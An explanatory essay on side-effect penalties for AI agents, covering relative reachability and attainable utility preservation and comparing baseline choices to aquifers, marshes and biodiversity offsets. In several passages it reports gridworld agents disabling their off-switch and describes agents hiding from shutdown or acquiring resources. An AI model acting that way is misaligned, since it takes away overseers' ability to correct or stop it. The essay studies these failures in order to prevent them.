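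Krakovna and colleagues' version compares the two futures at every later step and gives distant steps less weight. Permanent harm that begins k steps from now gets γᵏ of the weight it would get if it began now, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.996, harm that begins in 50 steps keeps 82% of its weight. If each step is a day, harm that begins in 50 years is about 18,250 steps away and keeps less than one part in 10³¹.

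Aquifers often respond on the slower of these timescales. When a well near a river starts pumping, it first draws on the groundwater around it, and the river loses water later. Hydrologists estimate the delay in days as a²S/T, where a is the distance in meters from the well to the river, S is the share of the aquifer's volume that drains, and T measures how easily water flows through it. For a well 5 kilometers away, with S at 0.2 and T at 500 square meters a day, the delay is 10,000 days, or about 27 years. By then, only around 28% of the pumped water has come out of the river. An agent that takes daily steps with a discount of 0.996 would incur almost no penalty for drying up that river.

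Long-lived gases pose the same problem. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, about 61% of a release is still in the air after 50 years, so a rollout that covers only the next few weeks contains almost none of the harm.

The designer can give distant harm more weight by using longer steps or a higher discount factor, γ. With daily steps, a γ of about 0.999989 leaves harm 50 years away with 82% of its weight. But in one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an AUP agent that learned without a model did best with γ near 0.996 and worse as γ approached 1, because it needed more experience to learn how its actions affected the other goals. A 50-year rollout also needs a model that stays accurate that long.

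Lindner and colleagues use a jumping agent to illustrate a further problem. In the rollout, the agent can't do anything after takeoff, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a crash that it would prevent in practice. The same problem arises for an agent filling a reservoir, because in its rollout nobody opens the gates once the reservoir is full. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead of inaction.

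### Many small steps

Natural systems can also change abruptly after a long series of small disturbances. Veluwemeer, one of the lakes the Dutch left beside newly reclaimed land, lost most of its underwater plants and turned murky in the late 1960s as phosphorus built up in it. The plants and clear water came back only after managers had cut phosphorus well below the level at which the lake had turned murky.

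Suppose a lake holds 20 units of phosphorus and turns murky at 30. Each extra unit that runs off the agent's fields into the lake brings a reward of 1. The deviation measure assigns 0.02 to a unit of phosphorus and 1 to the lake turning murky, and the penalty weight λ is 10. Each of the first nine units then earns 0.8 after the penalty. The tenth would earn 1 − 0.2 − 10, or −9.2, so the agent stops when the lake holds 29 units.

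The agent has used up all the safety margin, even though the result looks like a success. If a hot summer lowers the threshold to 28, the lake turns murky. The agent receives no penalty for this under the stepwise baseline, because the lake would have turned murky even if the agent had done nothing that day. Only a rollout that allowed for hot summers could have stopped the agent earlier. If the agent's model doesn't include the threshold, the penalty stays at 0.2 per unit, and the agent continues past 30.

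The form of the penalty can reduce the total for small steps even further. Suppose the penalty is the square of the change in phosphorus. Under the stepwise baseline, adding nine units at once gives a penalty of 81, while adding them one at a time gives a total of 9, because each comparison starts from the level the agent has already reached. The inaction baseline always compares the lake with its original 20 units, so the penalty at 29 units is 81 however the agent got there. If the penalty is proportional to the change instead, splitting the addition into steps doesn't lower the total under the stepwise baseline.

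Ten agents, each on its own farm, can do the same damage without any of them taking more than one step. Each agent's comparison includes the other nine agents as part of the background.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it often isn't when an agent has to control something continuously. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car crashes. This problem affects the stepwise baseline most, but the ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the agent took the wheel while the car was moving.

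A dangerous baseline also hides smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Much of the Dutch countryside is similar, since the polders would flood if the pumps stopped. An agent that ran the pumps could ruin a marsh in the process and still leave the land in better shape than the flooded baseline.

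A designer can use a more sensible baseline than doing nothing, such as last year's pumping schedule. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach to decisions such as whether to operate on a patient. It subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which the designer can name in advance or take from an existing policy. A baseline of this kind is probably the better choice for pumps and dams. But somebody has to know what a safe policy looks like, and if last year's schedule was already drying out the marsh, the agent can continue it without penalty.

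Some systems are so sensitive that almost any action changes them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of the weather, which an agent will eventually alter just by moving around. An agent with a very good physics model will be able to tell. A large λ makes such an agent do nothing, while a small λ lets it act, but the penalty may then not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues pass on a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single histories. For the river, the penalty would then depend on whether the farm makes a flooded village more likely, not on exactly where each bend will be in 2060. As of their 2021 paper, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

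The probabilities have to be up to date. Suppose the river has a 10% chance of moving in any year, and the flood comes this year. If the agent still compares the river with an average over all weather, a moved river looks unusual, and the agent has a reason to keep the river from moving.

### Which effects an agent should undo

Offsetting looked like a fault in the Vase experiment, and the stepwise baseline removes it completely. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that this goes too far. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, and once it is outside, a broken vase has become the default, so it has no reason to close the door.

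On the river plain, the agent might have to dig a ditch to bring in machinery. If nobody fills the ditch afterward, it will slowly drain a marsh. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the marsh when it digs, and filling the ditch later doesn't reduce that penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to repair temporary damage, which is among the most useful things a careful builder does.

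Flo, summarizing this work for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Lindner and colleagues explain which offsetting people want. An agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as an open door, and leave in place the effects that the task was for, such as an unbroken vase. If the designer has a causal graph of the task, the effects to leave in place are those that follow from reaching the goal. They note that this works only for tasks with a definite goal.

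Krakovna and colleagues proposed going back to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward instead. If the agent earns reward for every step in which the vase is safe, putting it back on the belt loses more reward than it avoids in penalties. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept bad side effects. Second, many tasks have no end point. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. On a farm, the second objection matters most, because the work starts again every spring.

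Flo's summary mentions another option for tasks with occasional rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. A diverted river would then become part of the baseline once the agent earns a reward. The agent would still have a reason to fill any ditch it dug after that, but a ditch it dug earlier would also become part of the baseline, unless the agent filled it before earning the reward or was penalized for the later damage through a rollout.

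None of this has displaced the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it and penalizes only harmful changes.

### How far back ecologists look

Ecologists also face a version of the starting-state problem. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there, so they didn't count earlier declines.

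Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages judge changes in nature. Of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, 55 showed older people holding higher baselines, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or noticed more decline. The same was true of 22 of the 23 measures for natural resources, mostly fish, though Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries studies that found no effect were never published. The review counted the direction of each result but not its size, which varies a great deal. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted species than the oldest, while several studies elsewhere found almost no difference.

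Official targets can have the same flaw. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how the UK's nature conservation committee set restoration goals in 2012 for Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The committee used data from the previous ten years, although the area had been losing species for two centuries. *How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* notes that many biodiversity measures start in the 1970s, after much of the extinction had happened. Places that had lost their most fragile species by then now seem stable because the species that remain are hardier.

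An AI agent's starting-state baseline resets every time its owner replaces the agent with a new version. Suppose each year's version is allowed to shrink a marsh by 2% of its size when that version starts. After 50 versions that each use the full allowance, about 36% of the marsh is left, and none of them has exceeded its limit. The stepwise baseline resets more often, at every step.

A fixed baseline further in the past would prevent this. The condition accounts in the UN's ecosystem accounting system use such a reference, and experts argued about which to choose. According to the United Nations' *2019 Forum of Experts in SEEA Experimental Ecosystem* (2019), using an ecosystem's natural state as the reference makes it possible to recognize that state in the accounts even where it supplies no known service. Others asked whether the reference could be a target people chose. Critics replied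 that statistics offices should stay away from value judgments, and that regions with different targets could not be compared. Participants also asked whether "natural" means an ecosystem with no people in it.

An accountant uses a natural reference only as a point on a scale, but an agent penalized for every departure from that reference has a reason to bring it about. If the reference for a farmed plain is the marsh that once covered it, the agent would reduce its penalty by flooding the farms. A fixed record of past conditions is probably safer as a limit on further losses than as a baseline to return to.

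### Trading one marsh for another

Developers in many countries must compensate for habitat they destroy, usually by restoring or protecting habitat elsewhere. These biodiversity offsets have little in common with the offsetting in the Vase experiment, because the original damage remains. The OECD's *Biodiversity offsets* gives their main aim as no net loss of biodiversity, or preferably a gain. Judging whether a project meets that aim requires a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without the project, and an inaction baseline requires the same kind of claim.

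Suppose a mine destroys 100 hectares of marsh, and its owner pays to protect another 1,000 hectares. The owner says that farmers would otherwise have drained a tenth of that land. If that is right, protecting it saves 100 hectares, which cancels the loss. The region still goes from 1,100 hectares of marsh to 1,000, so there is no net loss only when compared with a future in which the farmers drained their tenth. If they would really have drained only 2%, the protection saved 20 hectares and the project caused a net loss of 80.

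Many offsets depend on such claims. Researchers examined offsets in the Australian state of Victoria and found that 2,702 hectares already had nearly complete tree and shrub cover when they entered the scheme, while only 501 hectares had room for much regrowth. Protecting the 2,702 hectares could help only by preventing clearing that would otherwise have happened.

There is little evidence that offsets work. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, a global review, searched 15,715 articles and found 32 reports of ecological outcomes, covering more than 300,000 hectares. About a third of the policies and individual offsets reported no net loss, mostly in wetlands. Even that may overstate their success, because most studies measured area, and a new marsh can be as large as the old one without serving the same ecological functions. None of the four forest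 studies found a success, though about two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. The review also found no evidence of success for offsets that protect existing habitat. Offsets did better when developers had to provide much more land than they damaged. In simulations of regions in Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and Mozambique, every compensation policy still led to a net loss of biodiversity, partly because there was too little suitable land.

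An agent with an inaction baseline relies on the same kind of forecast as the mine's owner does. The baseline Marklund and colleagues use, a world with no agent, also includes whatever people would keep doing there. If the agent's model predicts that the neighbors will drain a marsh next year, the agent can drain it now and be penalized for only one year's difference, and nobody can check the prediction afterward because the marsh is gone.

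## How does relative reachability penalize lost possibilities?

Besides a baseline, an impact penalty needs a way to measure deviation from it. Krakovna and colleagues looked at what the agent could still bring about afterward. Trampling grass rules out very little, because the grass grows back. Counting the details that differ would be a poor measure, since trampled grass and a felled oak might each change one entry in the agent's model.

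Their measure starts from reachability, which is how easily the agent could get from state x to state y if getting there were its only aim:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the state, E is an average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent might do. If the discount γᵣ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching the state, however many steps it takes.

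The simplest deviation measure based on reachability is unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) is the reachability of the baseline state b from the actual state s. Breaking a vase makes the baseline unreachable, so the deviation is 1. Breaking a hundred vases also gives 1, so an agent whose task requires one irreversible act has no reason to avoid others.

This flaw decided the result in a gridworld called Box. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50, and each move costs 1. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so it still can't return to the exact starting state. Both routes therefore have a deviation of 1, so the agent took the shorter one. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, no better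 than having no penalty.

Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three. It takes every state x that the model contains and asks how much harder x has become to reach:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The difference R(b; x) − R(s; x) measures how much less reachable x is from s than from the baseline b. The max replaces negative differences with zero, so gains don't count. Dividing by |S|, the number of states, gives an average between 0 and 1. In Box, pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it to the right rules out far fewer.

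Relative reachability counts only losses, so gains can't cancel them. Suppose an agent turns a marsh into a reservoir, and as many states are reachable afterward as before. A penalty on the total number of reachable states would be zero, but relative reachability still counts the loss of every state that needed the marsh. The drawback is that the agent can increase its own power without penalty. In a gridworld with an off-switch, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains.

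### Sparing a wetland without knowing its use

In the four-state valley, building on dry ground earns 9 and draining the wetland earns 10. With γᵣ at 1, the reachabilities are:

| State | From the start | After building on dry ground | After draining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no field | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intact, field | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drained, field | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drained, no field | 1 | 1 | 1 |

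Draining makes two of the four states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5λ. Building on dry ground has no penalty, because the agent can clear the field and then do anything it could have done before. Dry ground therefore scores 9 and draining scores 10 − 0.5λ, so the agent spares the wetland whenever λ is greater than 2. It will still farm the dry ground however large λ is.

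The agent spares the wetland even though the calculation includes no information about floods, wells or anything else the wetland affects. This is the method's main appeal for protecting value that no one has discovered yet.

The agent has to know that the loss is permanent. Farmers in California's Central Valley could refill some of the aquifer, but they could not restore the space lost when the clay compacted. An agent that expected the aquifer to recover fully would calculate a penalty of zero for pumping, at least when γᵣ is 1.

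Slow recoveries are a related problem. Suppose each step is a year and the agent could restore the wetland with 30 years of work. With γᵣ at 1, all four states stay reachable after draining, so the penalty is zero and the agent drains. With γᵣ at 0.99, the deviation is about 0.13 for draining and 0.007 for building on dry ground, if the agent has to clear the dry field before it can drain. Any λ between about 8 and 1,200 then protects the wetland.

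Discounting accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for negative reward along the way. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step brings a huge negative reward. They suggest adding a term to account for this. For the Kissimmee River, the published formula would include the years that restoration took but not the money spent on it.

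### A wetland and a pebble

The formula also has consequences that are less welcome. The ones that follow are derivations from it, not experimental results.

Suppose a world has n separate features, each either intact or destroyed, and the agent can destroy any of them but can't restore any. The world has 2ⁿ states, and at the start the agent can reach them all. After it destroys one feature, it can reach only the half in which that feature is gone, so the deviation is 1/2. The deviation is the same whether the feature is a wetland or a unique pebble, and whether the world has two features or a thousand. In an example with two vases, Krakovna and colleagues also get 1/2 for breaking the first vase.

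The next loss rules out half of the remaining states, or a quarter of the total, and the one after that rules out an eighth. Under a stepwise baseline, the penalties are therefore λ/2, λ/4, λ/8 and so on. Their sum never reaches λ, so breaking a hundred vases counts as just under twice as bad as breaking one.

For natural systems, the penalty moves in the wrong direction, because what remains often becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Suppose a region has twelve marshes, draining each one earns 1, λ is 10, and one more marsh is worth 12/w to people when w remain.

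| Marsh drained | Penalty | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| Third | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Twelfth | 0.002 | 12 |

Draining only one marsh would leave the agent 4 worse off. Draining all twelve earns a reward of 12 and incurs a total penalty just under 10, so an agent that plans ahead and doesn't discount its rewards drains them all, and people lose 37. The designer can prevent this by setting λ above 12, but with a hundred marshes λ would have to be above 100, and the agent would then refuse to destroy a pebble for any reward below 50.

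An agent that arrived after people had drained three of the marshes would drain the other nine, even if it considered them one at a time, because each penalty would be below 1. The designer could prevent that by counting only the states that are still reachable when the agent starts, which would raise the first penalty back to 5.

Real features depend on one another and have more than two conditions, so the exact halving won't hold outside this model. The penalty then depends on how finely a model describes each thing. If it records ten water levels for a marsh but only "present" or "absent" for a pebble, permanently draining the marsh rules out nine tenths of the states, while losing the pebble rules out half. A hydrologist and a surveyor who value the marsh equally could therefore assign quite different penalties to draining it if they describe its water levels in different detail.

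### Weights bring the valuation problem back

Krakovna and colleagues recognized that people care about reaching some states much more than others. They proposed multiplying each state's term by a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback.

Choosing the weights is difficult, even in a world with only a wetland and a pebble. A designer might give each of the two states with an intact wetland a weight of 0.45, and each of the two drained states 0.05. Draining the wetland then produces a deviation of 0.9, but losing the pebble still produces a deviation of 0.5, because the states that contain the pebble have half of the total weight. A simpler solution is to treat states that differ only in the pebble as the same state, which reduces the penalty for losing the pebble to zero.

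In the AXRP interview, Krakovna favored something like the coarsest description of the world that still captures the differences people care about. It might distinguish a red vase from a green one but ignore the positions of their molecules. Krakovna hoped that an agent would learn suitable descriptions by doing tasks for people, but hadn't tried it.

With either remedy, somebody has to decide that the wetland matters and the pebble doesn't. Naiff and Goel give an extreme example of what can happen otherwise in *Low-impact agency* (2023). An agent works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure has to include some information about what matters to people.

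Learning the weights from human feedback is probably acceptable for unweighted value, since somebody already knows what the wetland does and can say so, but it removes much of the method's advantage for undiscovered value. If the feedback comes from people who regard marshes as wasteland, the agent will learn low weights for marshes. Equal weights avoid that mistake, although they also protect many things of little value, such as pebbles.

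Krakovna wasn't sure that an impact measure that has to learn human preferences is easier to build than an agent that learns them all directly. One possible advantage is that people could inspect the penalty separately from the rest of the reward, so a hydrologist, for example, could check how much weight it gives the marsh.

### Paying the agent to keep future tasks possible

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues revisited the question of why side effects matter and answered that people may want something else done later in the same place. A broken vase, for example, can't hold flowers for next week's dinner.

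They therefore gave the agent a bonus for staying able to complete a future task that it doesn't know yet. Each possible task i is to reach one particular state, and at each step before the current task ends the bonus is

λ(1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ]

F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. The factor 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at this step. When the current task ends, the agent receives the bonus without that factor. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

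This bonus can make an agent keep a river in its old channel. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added a reference agent, an imaginary copy that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents attempt the same future task, and the real one is rewarded only once both have finished. If the river would have moved anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs the old channel, so the real agent gains nothing by preserving it.

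Suppose γ is 0.9, and a task would take the reference agent 2 steps and the real agent 5. The real agent's reward is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. It would have been 0.81 if the agent had done nothing, so the loss is 0.22. The relative reachability formula gives the same 0.22. In worlds without chance events, the two methods create the same incentives, so both penalize each successive marsh less.

The experiments counted side effects per round in four gridworlds. In the last two, the agent collects coins while boxes are in its way, and each coin disappears permanently when the agent takes it.

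| Bonus | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a small neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Once the agent has taken a coin, it can't return to the starting state, so a bonus for being able to return gives it no reason to spare the boxes. The bonus for future tasks still gives it one. But with the network's estimates, the agent caused 12% of the side effects in the vase world and 35% in the world with three coins, which is discouraging for environments as complicated as a marsh.

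The tuning in these experiments was more realistic than in the 2018 paper, which picked each penalty weight using a hidden score for good behavior. Here the researchers used the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task or, when the network made the estimates, earned at least 90% of the task reward. A designer who doesn't know what a marsh does could tune a farm agent the same way.

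One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the method, asked whether such an agent would ever cook the eggs, since it might need them later for a cake. The same worry applies to any limited resource, including groundwater. But the bonus has a maximum, so a large enough reward for breakfast outweighs it. Lowering the bonus's weight until the agent finishes its task also prevents complete paralysis. The agent may still use too few or too many eggs, because the weight is tuned to the task and not to the value of the eggs.

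Another reviewer pointed out that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue. This is less of a problem if each task is to reach a complete state of the museum picked at random. If statues are either whole or broken, any particular statue is whole in half of those states, so the chance that none of ten sampled tasks requires it to be whole is only about one in a thousand.

### Larger worlds and other people's options

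The exact version of relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the computation grows with the square of the number of states. A valley with 20 binary features has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead. They also defined a version that gives partial credit for getting close to a target state, by some measure of distance. If that distance depends only on area, a new marsh as large as the old one gets full credit. The same shortcut makes many biodiversity offsets look better than they are.

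The agents in the relative reachability experiments learned from experience which states they could reach, over thousands of rounds that each began with a reset. A simulated vase that breaks in one round is whole again in the next. Nobody can reset a real wetland, so an agent would have to learn in a simulator that already shows which losses are permanent.

Reachability is also limited because it covers only what the agent itself could do. An agent with excavators might be able to restore a marsh that the villagers could not, and if it leaves without doing so, the villagers have lost the marsh for good. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still get it but shorter agents can't.

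Researchers tested planners that preserve other agents' options. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts about the world and blocked all three of the animals' goals. A plan that changed as few facts as possible changed 13, but still blocked all three goals. When the planner minimized blocked goals instead, it chose which squares to clean so that only one goal was blocked, though planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

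Klassen and colleagues could do this because they had written down what the beaver and the raccoon wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) have a similar requirement in *Be Considerate*, where they reward an agent for how well others will do. They want "others" to include processes such as climate and waterways. In one test, two agents shared a key, and an agent that ignored the other's reward left with the key. Returning it lowered the first agent's reward by 1 point and spared the second a loss of 90, so the first agent returned the key once the other's reward had a weight of just over 1/90. The experiments didn't include a waterway. A river has no reward of its own, so a designer would have to write one, and the paper leaves open where realistic values would come from.

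Recent work keeps the idea of lost options but doesn't use the full count of states. *POLAR* (2026) gives language-model agents' actions a graded reversibility score, using a structured description of how the objects involved are related. The evaluated version doesn't simulate the complete state after an action, so it can't count the futures the action rules out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as earlier work and builds on attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a set of other goals.

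## Does preserving the ability to pursue other goals protect natural resources?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. The designer does not want the agent to achieve these goals, and in the first experiments a computer generated them at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes the hope that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, which the designer never managed to write down. If so, an agent might spare a wetland because draining it would make it harder to pursue goals unrelated to floods or wells.

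### The formula

Turner and colleagues start with a quantity Qᵢ(s, a) for each auxiliary reward i. It is the discounted total of that reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for that goal. The penalty adds up the differences between taking the action and doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The formula takes the absolute value of each difference before adding them, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another. If draining a marsh means the agent could grow 3 more units of wheat but raise 3 fewer ducks, the penalty is 6, not 0.

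This number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue them if it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty weight λ is therefore the reward the agent would give up to avoid losing all of its abilities. In most of the team's experiments, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the round. It could then pursue no other goals, so the scaled penalty was 1 and its net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

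Relative reachability is a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary reward for each state and penalizes only losses. AUP can use far fewer auxiliary rewards than there are states, so it needs much less computation.

### The valley with random goals

In the four-state valley, suppose the designer generates many auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. With little discounting, the agent's ability to pursue one of these goals depends almost entirely on the best state it can reach and stay in. The highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. At the start the agent can reach all four states, so the best is worth 4/5 on average. After draining the wetland it can reach only two, and the average falls to 2/3. Dividing the loss of 2/15 by 4/5 gives a scaled penalty of 1/6.

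Draining therefore scores 10 − λ/6. Building on dry ground scores about 9 because all four states remain reachable. So the agent spares the wetland when λ exceeds 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for building on dry ground is at most about λ/80, and any λ between about 7 and 700 protects the wetland.

This comfortable range depends on the model being small. Suppose the model has ten features, including the wetland, each either intact or destroyed. Of its 1,024 states, 512 remain reachable after the wetland is drained. The best of 512 random numbers is almost as high as the best of 1,024, so the scaled penalty is only 1/1,026. The designer would need a λ above 1,026 to protect the wetland, or above a million with twenty features. Under relative reachability, the deviation for the same loss is 1/2 however many features there are.

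The designer could instead build each auxiliary reward by giving random values to the two conditions of every feature and averaging them. The scaled penalty for draining is then 1/40 in the model with ten features, which is much easier to work with. But the designer has to decide which features a goal can be about, and if they leave out the marsh, draining it carries no penalty.

In one respect AUP does better than relative reachability, which penalizes each successive loss less. Take the region with twelve marshes again, where the agent earns 1 for draining each marsh, and let every state have a random value. With λ at 20, the penalties are:

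| Marshes before draining one | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 5 |

The agent drains eight marshes and stops with four left. If each marsh is worth 12/w to people when w remain, they lose about 12 while the agent earns 8, which is not a good result. Still, the penalty rises as marshes get scarcer, as their value often does.

### Why gains count as impact

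Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal. Hiding from them increases all of its abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it to hide.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that collects resources in case it needs them. Suppose a neighbor offers the agent water rights to the next valley, for today only, and the rights would let it bring about eight states instead of four. The average value of the best state rises from 4/5 to 8/9, and the scaled penalty is 1/9, two thirds of the penalty for draining the wetland.

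If the neighbor's offer stays open, though, a one-step comparison gives almost no penalty for accepting it, because an agent that does nothing today can still accept tomorrow. Simulating further ahead helps only if the opportunity ends before the simulation does. Groundwater that anyone may pump stays available for decades, so an agent could take control of it with hardly any penalty for the power it gains.

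Penalizing gains also discourages repairs. Suppose the agent starts in a valley that somebody else has drained, and has one chance to restore the wetland. Restoring it would raise the average value of the best state from 2/3 to 4/5, which gives a scaled penalty of 1/5. This is larger than the penalty for draining the wetland.

### Five small worlds

In three of Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds, an ordinary reinforcement learner caused damage by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its off-switch. The other two, with the rescued vase and the moving pallet, tested whether the penalty itself caused problems. The learning agents practiced for 6,000 rounds, acting at random for the first 4,000. The researchers gave 1 point for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, but the agent could not see this deduction.

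With AUP, the agent reached its goal without wedging the crate or bumping into the person, although nobody had told it that crates or people mattered. The researchers normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough to protect the crate.

The off-switch test was harder. The AUP agent that learned by trial and error compared outcomes only one step ahead. It disabled the switch unless the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at that weight it couldn't do its task. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model left the switch alone. Another planner looked just as far ahead but penalized only losses in its ability to pursue other goals, and it disabled the switch.

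Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and also penalized gains. Their results are therefore better evidence for that baseline and for penalizing gains than for using random goals.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife, the set of test games used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), has billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie nearby but do not affect the reward. These patterns are more like a marsh than a vase is, because a small disturbance can spread through them long after the agent has left. The researchers measured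 side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

An agent could not have learned to pursue random values assigned to billions of states, so the team trained a small neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. In a standard run, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect views, then spent a million steps learning how high it could push the number. It learned the task itself, with the penalty, over the remaining 3.9 million steps. The team compared this agent with one that learned by the same method without a penalty.

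| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

The third task was the hardest, and the AUP agent did better on it in every way, finishing in two thirds of the time. An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every changed cell, usually earned no reward on that task because so much changed without its involvement. On the second and fourth tasks, the agent with the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward.

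Oddly, the penalty raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning toward useful behavior. If they are right, some of AUP's success in SafeLife has little to do with preserving abilities. They also could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, even though more had helped in the gridworlds.

The team chose its settings on the first task and then applied them to the others, which makes the results on those other tasks more convincing. But it tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase when an agent trained on more levels. An agent could also do serious damage during training, before learning to avoid it.

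The dissertation's later work was mostly theoretical. One chapter describes side effects as a game between a person and an agent, in which the person reveals the true goal only after the agent has started acting. The agent solves the game by maximizing its average performance over the goals the person might plausibly reveal. This gives a clearer reason for keeping options open than random goals do, but somebody has to decide which goals are plausible. For a valley, the list would surely include keeping wells clean, but not harvesting a medicine that nobody has discovered.

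### Do abilities rise and fall together?

AUP assumes that abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues support this with everyday examples, such as a person who goes hiking being unable to get to the airport as quickly. They also cite the five random rewards as evidence, arguing that if abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

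The valley suggests a simpler explanation. Draining the wetland rules out two of the four states, so a random goal has an even chance of losing its best state. The chance that five random goals all keep theirs is 1 in 32, so at least one would register the loss 97% of the time, even though the values each goal gives to different states are completely unrelated. Five goals are enough here because draining rules out a large share of everything the agent could do. If an action rules out only 1% of the states, five random goals miss it 95% of the time, and the designer would need about 300 to have a 95% chance that at least one registers it.

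Preserving the ability to pursue other goals probably works best at protecting things that almost every goal requires, such as energy, freedom to move and staying switched on. These are sources of the agent's own power. Few of the agent's possible goals require a particular wetland, and some, such as growing wheat, may be easier to achieve without it. An AUP agent is likely to treat losing its electricity supply as a much greater impact than losing a species of frog.

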